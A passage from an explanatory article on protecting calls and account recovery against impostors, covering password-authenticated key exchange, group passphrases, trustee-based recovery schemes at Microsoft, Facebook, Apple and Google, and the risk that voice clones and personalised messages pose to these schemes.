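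An impostor has to type a phrase to take part, so each run tests only one guess, and a wrong guess makes the check fail visibly. Recording the messages doesn't help, because they contain nothing the impostor could check further guesses against. Relaying the messages also fails, because an impostor between the two phones has different encryption keys. The father's and daughter's phones then combine the phrase with different fingerprints and get different numbers.

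Password-authenticated key exchange, an idea from 1992, uses the phrase to create the encryption key itself. In one later version, both phones turn the phrase into a number w and use three public numbers, g, M and N, chosen so that nobody knows how M and N relate to g:

1. The father's phone picks a random number a and sends X = g^a × M^w. The daughter's phone picks b and sends Y = g^b × N^w.
2. The father's phone divides Y by N^w, which leaves g^b, and raises the result to the power a. The daughter's phone divides X by M^w, which leaves g^a, and raises the result to the power b. Both now have g^(ab).
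3. Each phone turns this number, together with w and the messages exchanged, into an encryption key. It then sends a check value calculated from the key, and the call goes ahead only if both values are right.

If the phrase is wrong, the division gives the wrong number and the keys don't match. Someone who records X can't use it to test guesses later, because any phrase could have produced the same X with a different a. An impostor who takes part must choose one phrase before sending a message, so again gets one guess per run. An impostor who only relays the messages connects the father to his real daughter, on a call the impostor can't understand or alter.

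The app should still stop after a few failed runs, and the secret has to be hard to guess. Alexander and Goldberg suggested that people without an agreed secret could use a hint, such as the name of the film they watched together last week. That would have stopped most strangers in 2007, but an attacker who has the ticket receipt or streaming history now needs only one guess.

Neither protocol stops someone from coaxing the phrase out of the daughter beforehand. Both also require the same software on each phone, so they do not protect an ordinary voice call.

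### Phrases for groups

A family or a team may want one phrase that everybody knows. Suppose each member has a 2% chance per year of leaking it, for example by typing it into a message or telling a convincing impostor. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one of n members leaks it is 1 − 0.98^n. For a family of five this is about 10%, but for a group of 50 it is:

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

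If the phrase changes every month, a leaked phrase works for a month at most. The chance that any one month's phrase leaks falls to about 8%, but the chance of at least one leak during the year is still 64%.

The group could instead agree on a separate phrase for each pair of members, or give each member a private key. With a private key, a member's phone proves who she is by signing a random number, as with the digital credentials described earlier. The phone must also sign the call's encryption keys, or an impostor could relay the signature. The table compares the three options for a group of 50.

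| | One common phrase | Pairwise phrases | Signed keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets in the whole group | 1 | 1,225 | 50 |
| Secrets each member keeps | 1 | 49 | 1, stored on a phone |
| What an impostor can do after one member leaks everything | Pose as anyone to anyone | Pose as that member to anyone, or as anyone to that member | Pose as that member to anyone |
| What the group must replace | The phrase, for all 50 members | 49 phrases | 1 key |

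The chance that somebody leaks a secret is still 64% if members are equally careless under each system, but a leak does less harm when members don't all share the same secret. Pairwise phrases suit a family or a small team, because 49 phrases are too many for most people to remember. Signed keys suit larger groups if members first check that each key belongs to the right person. An organiser can do this by meeting all 50 members and signing their keys, but everyone then has to trust the organiser. Members can compare key fingerprints themselves instead, but many won't do it properly, as Alexander and Goldberg found with chat users.

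Companies also have safeguards that families lack. In 2024 a finance employee at Arup, an engineering firm, sent $25 million to thieves after a video meeting with people he believed were senior executives. TechTarget's *Deepfake era demands proof-based security, not just awareness* lists agreed phrases among the controls for such requests, along with confirmation through two separate channels and approval by a second named person. An impostor who has learned the phrase would still have to deceive the second approver.

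Signed keys stop working when a member loses the phone that holds her key. She can create a new key on a new phone, but the others must check that it is hers. One or two members can do this by asking for a phrase they agreed with her in person. A trustee can use the same check before passing on a recovery code.

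## Recovery through trusted people

Trustee-based recovery lets a user who has lost her phone, laptop and saved recovery code regain access through people who can recognize her. She chooses a few trustees in advance, and if she is locked out, she asks them for codes that let her back in. The service relies on the trustees to tell her from an impostor instead of asking for facts about her life, so an attacker with a full record of her personal data would still have to fool them.

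### A colleague's vouching code

An early design, by Brainard, Juels and colleagues (2006), in *Fourth-Factor Authentication*, was for offices where employees logged in with a PIN and a token, a small device that shows a new number every minute. Someone who had left her token at home normally rang the help desk, and vendors put the cost of a reset by help-desk staff at $15 to $30. Under the new design, she could ask a colleague instead:

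1. She phones or visits her helper, a colleague whom the company has assigned to vouch for her.
2. The helper makes sure he recognises her voice or face, and asks her questions if in doubt.
3. He logs in with his own token and PIN and enters her name.
4. The server checks that he is one of her helpers and shows him a short code.
5. He tells her the code, and she types it with her own PIN within about three minutes.
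6. She chooses a temporary password that lasts a day or two, and the server notifies both of them.

A single guess at the 20-bit code had about a 1 in a million chance of being right, but the helper could request a code whenever he liked. Only the user's PIN stopped him from logging in as her, and Brainard and colleagues recognised impersonation by helpers as the main new risk. They also worried that if the process were too easy, people who vouched for colleagues every day would stop checking carefully.

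### Three experiments at Microsoft

In *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know*, Schechter, Egelman and Reeder (2009) adapted the idea for people who had forgotten their Hotmail password. These users had no PIN, so the trustees' codes alone had to be enough to reset the password. The prototype therefore required codes from three of the user's four trustees. Each trustee had to say why she wanted the code and type a pledge that her answer was true. The website warned her about fraud if she was responding to an email or to somebody else's request.

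The first experiment tested whether real users could get back into their accounts. In spring 2008, Hotmail users each named four people they would choose as trustees. That September, the researchers invited 43 of them to collect three codes from their trustees, and offered gift cards of up to $50 to the fastest. Thirteen never opened the instructions, and 11 more dropped out before reaching a trustee. Seventeen of the remaining 19 got all three codes, eight of them within 100 minutes and 12 within a day. Of the two who failed, one got only two codes because she had asked by text message, which is easy to forge, and two trustees refused. The other had registered invalid email addresses for all her trustees.

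The success rate of 89% (17 of 19) leaves out two people who couldn't remember their trustees and didn't look them up. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 81%. Forgetting was common even among people who did well. Of the 18 who got at least two codes, 13 had to ask the website for the list of their trustees, although this added two hours to their contest time. They had chosen those trustees only four to six months earlier.

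The second experiment tested an attack that software could carry out on thousands of people. Fifteen Hotmail users opened new email accounts in their own names and sent their potential trustees one of two form messages asking for help. An impostor who knew only the names and addresses could have sent the same messages. Schechter and colleagues recorded outcomes for 89 trustees. Four (4%) supplied a code or the email needed to get one, 52 contacted the real account holder, and 33 apparently did nothing.

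Phone calls from people close to the account holder succeeded much more often. In the third experiment, nine pairs, mostly couples or friends of at least five years, called each other's trustees and tried to talk them into giving up a code. Of 42 calls, 19 (45%) succeeded. The success rate was 56% (14 of 25) when the caller already knew the trustee and 29% (5 of 17) when the two were strangers.

Suspicion explained few of the failed calls. According to the callers, five trustees were unwilling to help, 14 were unable to get the code, and four were too confused. Of the 24 trustees who either gave callers what they needed or refused, 79% gave it. A website that was easier to use would therefore have helped attackers as well as users.

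These experiments are a poor guide to what AI could do. The form emails contained nothing personal, but a language model could write each trustee a different message based on years of correspondence, so 4% is probably too low. The 45% is harder to adjust because many of the trustees knew the callers, an advantage few criminals have, but the callers had no software to copy the account holder's voice.

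### How many trustees to require

Requiring several trustees makes an impostor's task harder, but it also makes recovery harder for the real user. Suppose a user has n trustees, the service requires codes from k of them, and an impostor has the same chance p of fooling each one. If the trustees' decisions are independent, the impostor's chance of getting at least k codes is:

P = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

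C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trustees from n. For three out of four, the formula becomes:

P = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

The same formula gives the real user's chance of success if p is the chance of reaching each trustee.

| Codes needed from four trustees | Impostor, 10% chance with each | Impostor, 50% chance with each | Real user, each trustee reachable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
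| 1 | 34% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 69% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 31% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 6% | 41% |

Requiring three out of four trustees looks like a good compromise if trustees are hard to fool, but not if an impostor can fool half of them. At the 45% rate from the phone experiment, the impostor would succeed about 24% of the time.

The assumption that trustees err independently is also doubtful, because the attacker uses the same material against all of them. All four hear a voice cloned from the same recording, and the private details that make each call convincing come from the same mail archive. An impostor who fools one trustee will therefore probably fool the others.

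For example, suppose an attacker has a good clone and a full archive for one victim in ten, and can fool each of that victim's trustees 91% of the time. For everyone else, the chance is 1%. The average is still 10%, so the formula would give a risk of 0.4%. But the attacker gets three codes from about 96% of the well-documented victims, so the true risk across all victims is about 9.6%. Requiring five codes from seven trustees would not reduce it.

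The real user's chances of reaching each trustee are not independent either. If someone steals her bag on a family holiday, the trustees travelling with her may have lost their phones too.

### Recovery contacts at Facebook, Apple and Google

Facebook introduced a scheme called Trusted Friends in 2011 and redesigned it as Trusted Contacts in 2013. The user chose three to five friends and needed codes from three of them to regain access. SecurityWeek's *Facebook Lets Friends Help Unlock Accounts* quotes the company describing it as a way to avoid having to remember the answer to a security question. Because people forget whom they chose, Facebook asked a locked-out user to name one of the friends and then showed her the rest.

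Facebook withdrew the scheme in 2022 without giving a reason, according to WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2022). KOB's *Facebook password security* describes how this affected the writer's mother, who had changed her phone number and could no longer open her old Hotmail account. Because friends could no longer vouch for her, she had to start a new Facebook account and lost her photographs.

Apple and Google now let users choose recovery contacts, and a user needs help from only one contact. This makes recovery easier, but if an impostor has a 10% chance of fooling each of five contacts, he has a 41% chance of fooling at least one. Both companies therefore depend heavily on their other checks.

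An Apple user can name up to five contacts. Apple's *Account recovery contact security* explains how this also protects encrypted data that Apple itself can't read. The user's device encrypts a recovery key, gives the encrypted copy to the contact, and gives Apple the key that decrypts it. Neither can read the user's data alone. When she is locked out, recovery works like this:

1. She verifies some account information, then contacts her friend in person or by phone.
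2. The friend's device generates a six-digit code, and the friend tells her the code.
3. She types it into her new device, which uses a password-authenticated key exchange to open a secure connection to the friend's device.
4. The friend's device sends its part of the key, along with a secret that authorises Apple to release the other part and reset the password.

If the account is in active use, the claimant must also supply a recent device passcode or an iCloud security code. This check should stop many impostors, since an owner who uses her account every day is probably not locked out. It gives less protection to an owner who has stopped using her account, for example during a long hospital stay.

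Apple's *Get a recovery code for a friend or family member* tells contacts to give a code only to the friend directly. On recent versions of Apple's software, two people who are together can hold one phone over the other instead of using a code.

Google introduced recovery contacts in October 2025, as Weatherbed (2025) reported in *Google will let friends help you recover an account*. A user can have up to ten. Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts* says the locked-out user gets a number valid for 15 minutes and gives it to her contact, who has to pick it from three numbers shown on the contact's device. A contact who responds to an unexpected prompt by tapping a number at random has a one in three chance of choosing correctly. This check does not stop an impostor who phones the contact and reads out the right number.

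Google also uses delays. A new contact can't help with recovery until seven days after accepting, so a thief who briefly gets into an account can't immediately use an accomplice as a contact. If Google requires more verification after a contact confirms the request, it puts the account on hold and notifies the owner, who can refuse the request. Accounts in its Advanced Protection Program, which is for people at high risk of attack, can't have recovery contacts.

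NIST treats a recovery contact mainly as another address for a code. Its rules, written by Temoshok and colleagues, allow a service to give the contact an extra 24 hours to pass the code on. The service must let users see and change their contacts, and should remind them yearly to review them. Codes from two contacts count as one method, so recovering an account with two-factor login requires a contact's code plus something else, such as a saved code. The rules include no instructions for how a contact should check who is asking for the code.

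### Guardians for cryptocurrency wallets

Trustees matter even more to people who hold cryptocurrency themselves, because they may have no company that can replace a lost key or reverse a theft. Some wallet makers call trustees guardians. *SoK* (2026), a survey of recovery methods for cryptocurrency, covers rebuilding a lost key and moving the account to a new key.

A smart-contract wallet puts the user's money under the control of a blockchain program, which accepts a new key for the account if enough guardians approve. *Digital Inheritance in Web3* (2023) reports that the wallets Argent and Loopring let users choose three to seven guardians. Mishra, Colombo and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo* that both wallets require approval from a majority of them.

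Secret sharing rebuilds the old key from pieces, called shares. *Mission Impossible* (2021) gives the example of Vault12, which stores the shares on the phones of people the owner recruits. It uses Shamir's method, which can divide a key among four people so that any three can recover it. The software treats the key as a number, s, picks two random numbers, a and b, and calculates:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

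It keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. The four trustees receive f(1), f(2), f(3) and f(4). For example, if s is 42, a is 17, b is 5 and the prime is 97, their shares are 64, 96, 41 and 93. The first three trustees can recover the key with:

s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 192 − 288 + 41 = −55

Adding 97 gives 42. Two trustees learn nothing about s from their shares, because every possible value of s fits those shares equally well. Real systems use far larger numbers, so nobody can find the key by trying every possible value.

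The mathematics protects the shares but doesn't stop trustees from handing them to an impostor. Once he has three, he can combine them on his own computer, where no service can delay him or alert the owner. A smart-contract wallet can impose a waiting period and ignore a guardian whom the owner has removed. Mishra and colleagues point out that with secret sharing, a former friend's share keeps working until the owner changes the vault's key and distributes new shares.

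### Attacks by trustees and chains of stolen accounts

One of the trustees may be an attacker. If each of five trustees independently has a 2% chance of turning against the user, the chance that three do is 0.008%. But a divorce might turn several in-laws against her at once, so she should choose people from different parts of her life.

It also helps if the trustees don't know who the others are, since they then can't easily conspire. But this conflicts with one of Schechter and colleagues' suggestions for helping forgetful users, which was to tell the trustees about each other so that any of them could remind the user of the rest.

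An attacker who takes over a trustee's account can act as that trustee. Gong and Wang (2014), in *On the Security of Trustee-based Social Authentications*, studied how such thefts can spread. Suppose a user has five trustees, the service requires three codes, and an attacker's message fools each trustee 5% of the time, about the rate in the Microsoft email experiment. His chance of getting in is about 0.1%. If he already controls two of the trustees' accounts, he needs only one more code, and his chance rises to 14%. If he controls three, he is certain to get in, and he can then use the user's account to attack anyone who chose her as a trustee.

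Gong and Wang simulated this on three real social networks. They assumed that everyone with at least ten friends had joined the scheme and chosen as trustees the people with whom they shared the most friends. The attacker started with the accounts of 1,000 people who were trustees for many others, then made ten rounds of attacks.

| Network | Users in the scheme | Accounts taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
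| Flickr | 233,067 | about 190,000 | 82% |
| Google+ | 3,144,370 | about 660,000 | 21% |
| Twitter | 4,540,483 | about 3,760,000 | 83% |

This was a worst case, in which everyone adopted the system and no victims recovered their accounts. When the service spread the trustee role evenly, so that nobody vouched for very many people, the number of stolen Twitter accounts fell by a factor of 53. Requiring four codes instead of three reduced the total about tenfold, and so did returning 40% of stolen accounts to their owners in each round.

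Even with trusteeships spread evenly, attackers took over nearly every account in the scheme once the chance of fooling a trustee passed about 30%. The callers in the Microsoft phone experiment succeeded 45% of the time. They were friends and relatives making a few dozen calls, so the figure doesn't show that a criminal could do as well against millions of people. But cheap, personalised messages and cloned voices would make that more feasible.

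Google lets one person act as a recovery contact for at most 25 accounts, which limits how many other accounts an attacker can target through one stolen account. But a user needs only one contact, so an attacker who controls that contact's account doesn't have to fool anyone else and only has to pass Google's remaining checks.

### Countermeasures against an AI impostor

No published experiment appears to have tested trustees against AI impersonation. The listening studies described earlier suggest that many people would accept a cloned voice, but the participants weren't protecting a friend's account. The table shows the evidence for each countermeasure alongside what a voice clone and the full record would change.

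| Countermeasure | Evidence so far | Likely effect of AI impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings to trustees | Only 4% fell for form emails, but 45% of phone calls worked | Much weaker, because a trustee who hears a clone believes she has spoken to her friend |
| Meeting in person | No test in a recovery system | Very little, because a clone can't turn up |
| Agreed phrase | No test in a recovery system | Little, if the phrase is random and unrecorded |
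| Waiting period | No published test | Little, unless the attacker can delete the notices |
| Alerts to the owner | 52 of 89 trustees contacted the owner after a form email | Weaker, because a trustee who is fooled has nothing to report |
| Hidden trustee list | Simulations only | Weaker, because the record shows who is close to the user |

The weakness of the warnings is the biggest problem for existing systems. In 2009, the remedy for forged emails was to tell trustees to speak to the account holder by phone. Apple still allows people to pass on the code by phone, but a familiar voice no longer confirms who is calling.

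Meeting in person solves this problem but makes trustees harder to reach. If a user can meet each of four trustees only half the time, she has a 31% chance of collecting three codes, the same chance as an impostor who fools each of them half the time. If she needs a code from only one of five contacts, her chance is 97%. In-person checks therefore suit systems that require a single trustee.

For trustees who live far away, an agreed phrase is the best substitute. Suppose an impostor fools half the trustees who don't ask for the phrase and none who do. If one trustee in five forgets to ask, his chance with each trustee falls from 50% to 10%, and his chance of getting at least three of four codes falls from 31% to 0.4%. Each trustee should have a separate phrase and should still call the user's known number before giving out a code.

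A waiting period can work without anyone recognising a voice, but only if the notice reaches the owner at an address or device the attacker doesn't control.

Trustees can also raise the alarm. Schechter and colleagues calculated how much this helps if the first report is enough to stop an attack. Let c be the chance that a trustee gives the impostor a code and d the chance that she does nothing. Otherwise, she reports him. If he approaches four trustees in turn and needs three codes, his chance of success is:

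P = c³(1 + 3d)

Given the results of the email experiment, this is 0.019%. For an impostor who fools half the trustees, it is 31% if nobody reports him and 12.5% if every trustee he fails to fool does. Alerts therefore help most when impersonation is poor, and can't make up for trustees who are easy to fool.

Reports become more effective when the attacker has to approach many people. Apollo, a prototype by Mishra and colleagues, uses this by hiding the trustees among all the user's contacts. The trustees' phones store real shares, the other contacts' phones store decoys, and nobody can tell them apart. After losing her devices, the user gets back in touch with people as she normally would. Her new phone collects the shares and tries combinations until it finds the key, so she doesn't need to remember who her trustees were.

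They simulated attacks on a user with 150 contacts, 20 of them trustees, and a threshold of half. The strongest attacker knew 30% of the trustees, had a 50% chance of getting the data from each person he approached, and had a 5% chance of being reported each time. He succeeded less than 0.1% of the time. The same attacker succeeded 30% of the time if nobody reported him, so most of the protection came from the reports.

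The 5% reporting rate is an assumption, and nobody has tested Apollo with users. Good impersonation could lower that rate considerably. Apollo's phones send the data after two people reconnect, so an impostor could pose as an old friend with a new number and never mention a recovery, which would give the contact little reason to be suspicious.

Keeping the trustee list off the recovery page, without using Apollo's decoys, could lock out legitimate users. Most users in the Microsoft experiment needed the list, and Gong and Wang argue that hiding it would make recovery unreliable. Hiding it also conceals little from an attacker with the full record, since call logs show whom the user calls most. Google emails the user when someone agrees to be her contact, so a copy of her mailbox may also contain the list.

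Reeder and Schechter (2011) recommended using trustees as a last resort or together with another method, and gave the example of a security question plus any one of four trustees. A saved recovery code would now be a much better second method than the question. An impostor who fools each trustee half the time has a 94% chance of getting a code from at least one of the four. If he also has to name the user's first pet, which the researched attack described earlier did 11% of the time, he gets in about 10% of the time. If he instead needs a printed recovery code, which he has a 0.1% chance of obtaining, he gets in about 0.09% of the time. Users who can't find their printed code, however, couldn't recover their accounts this way.
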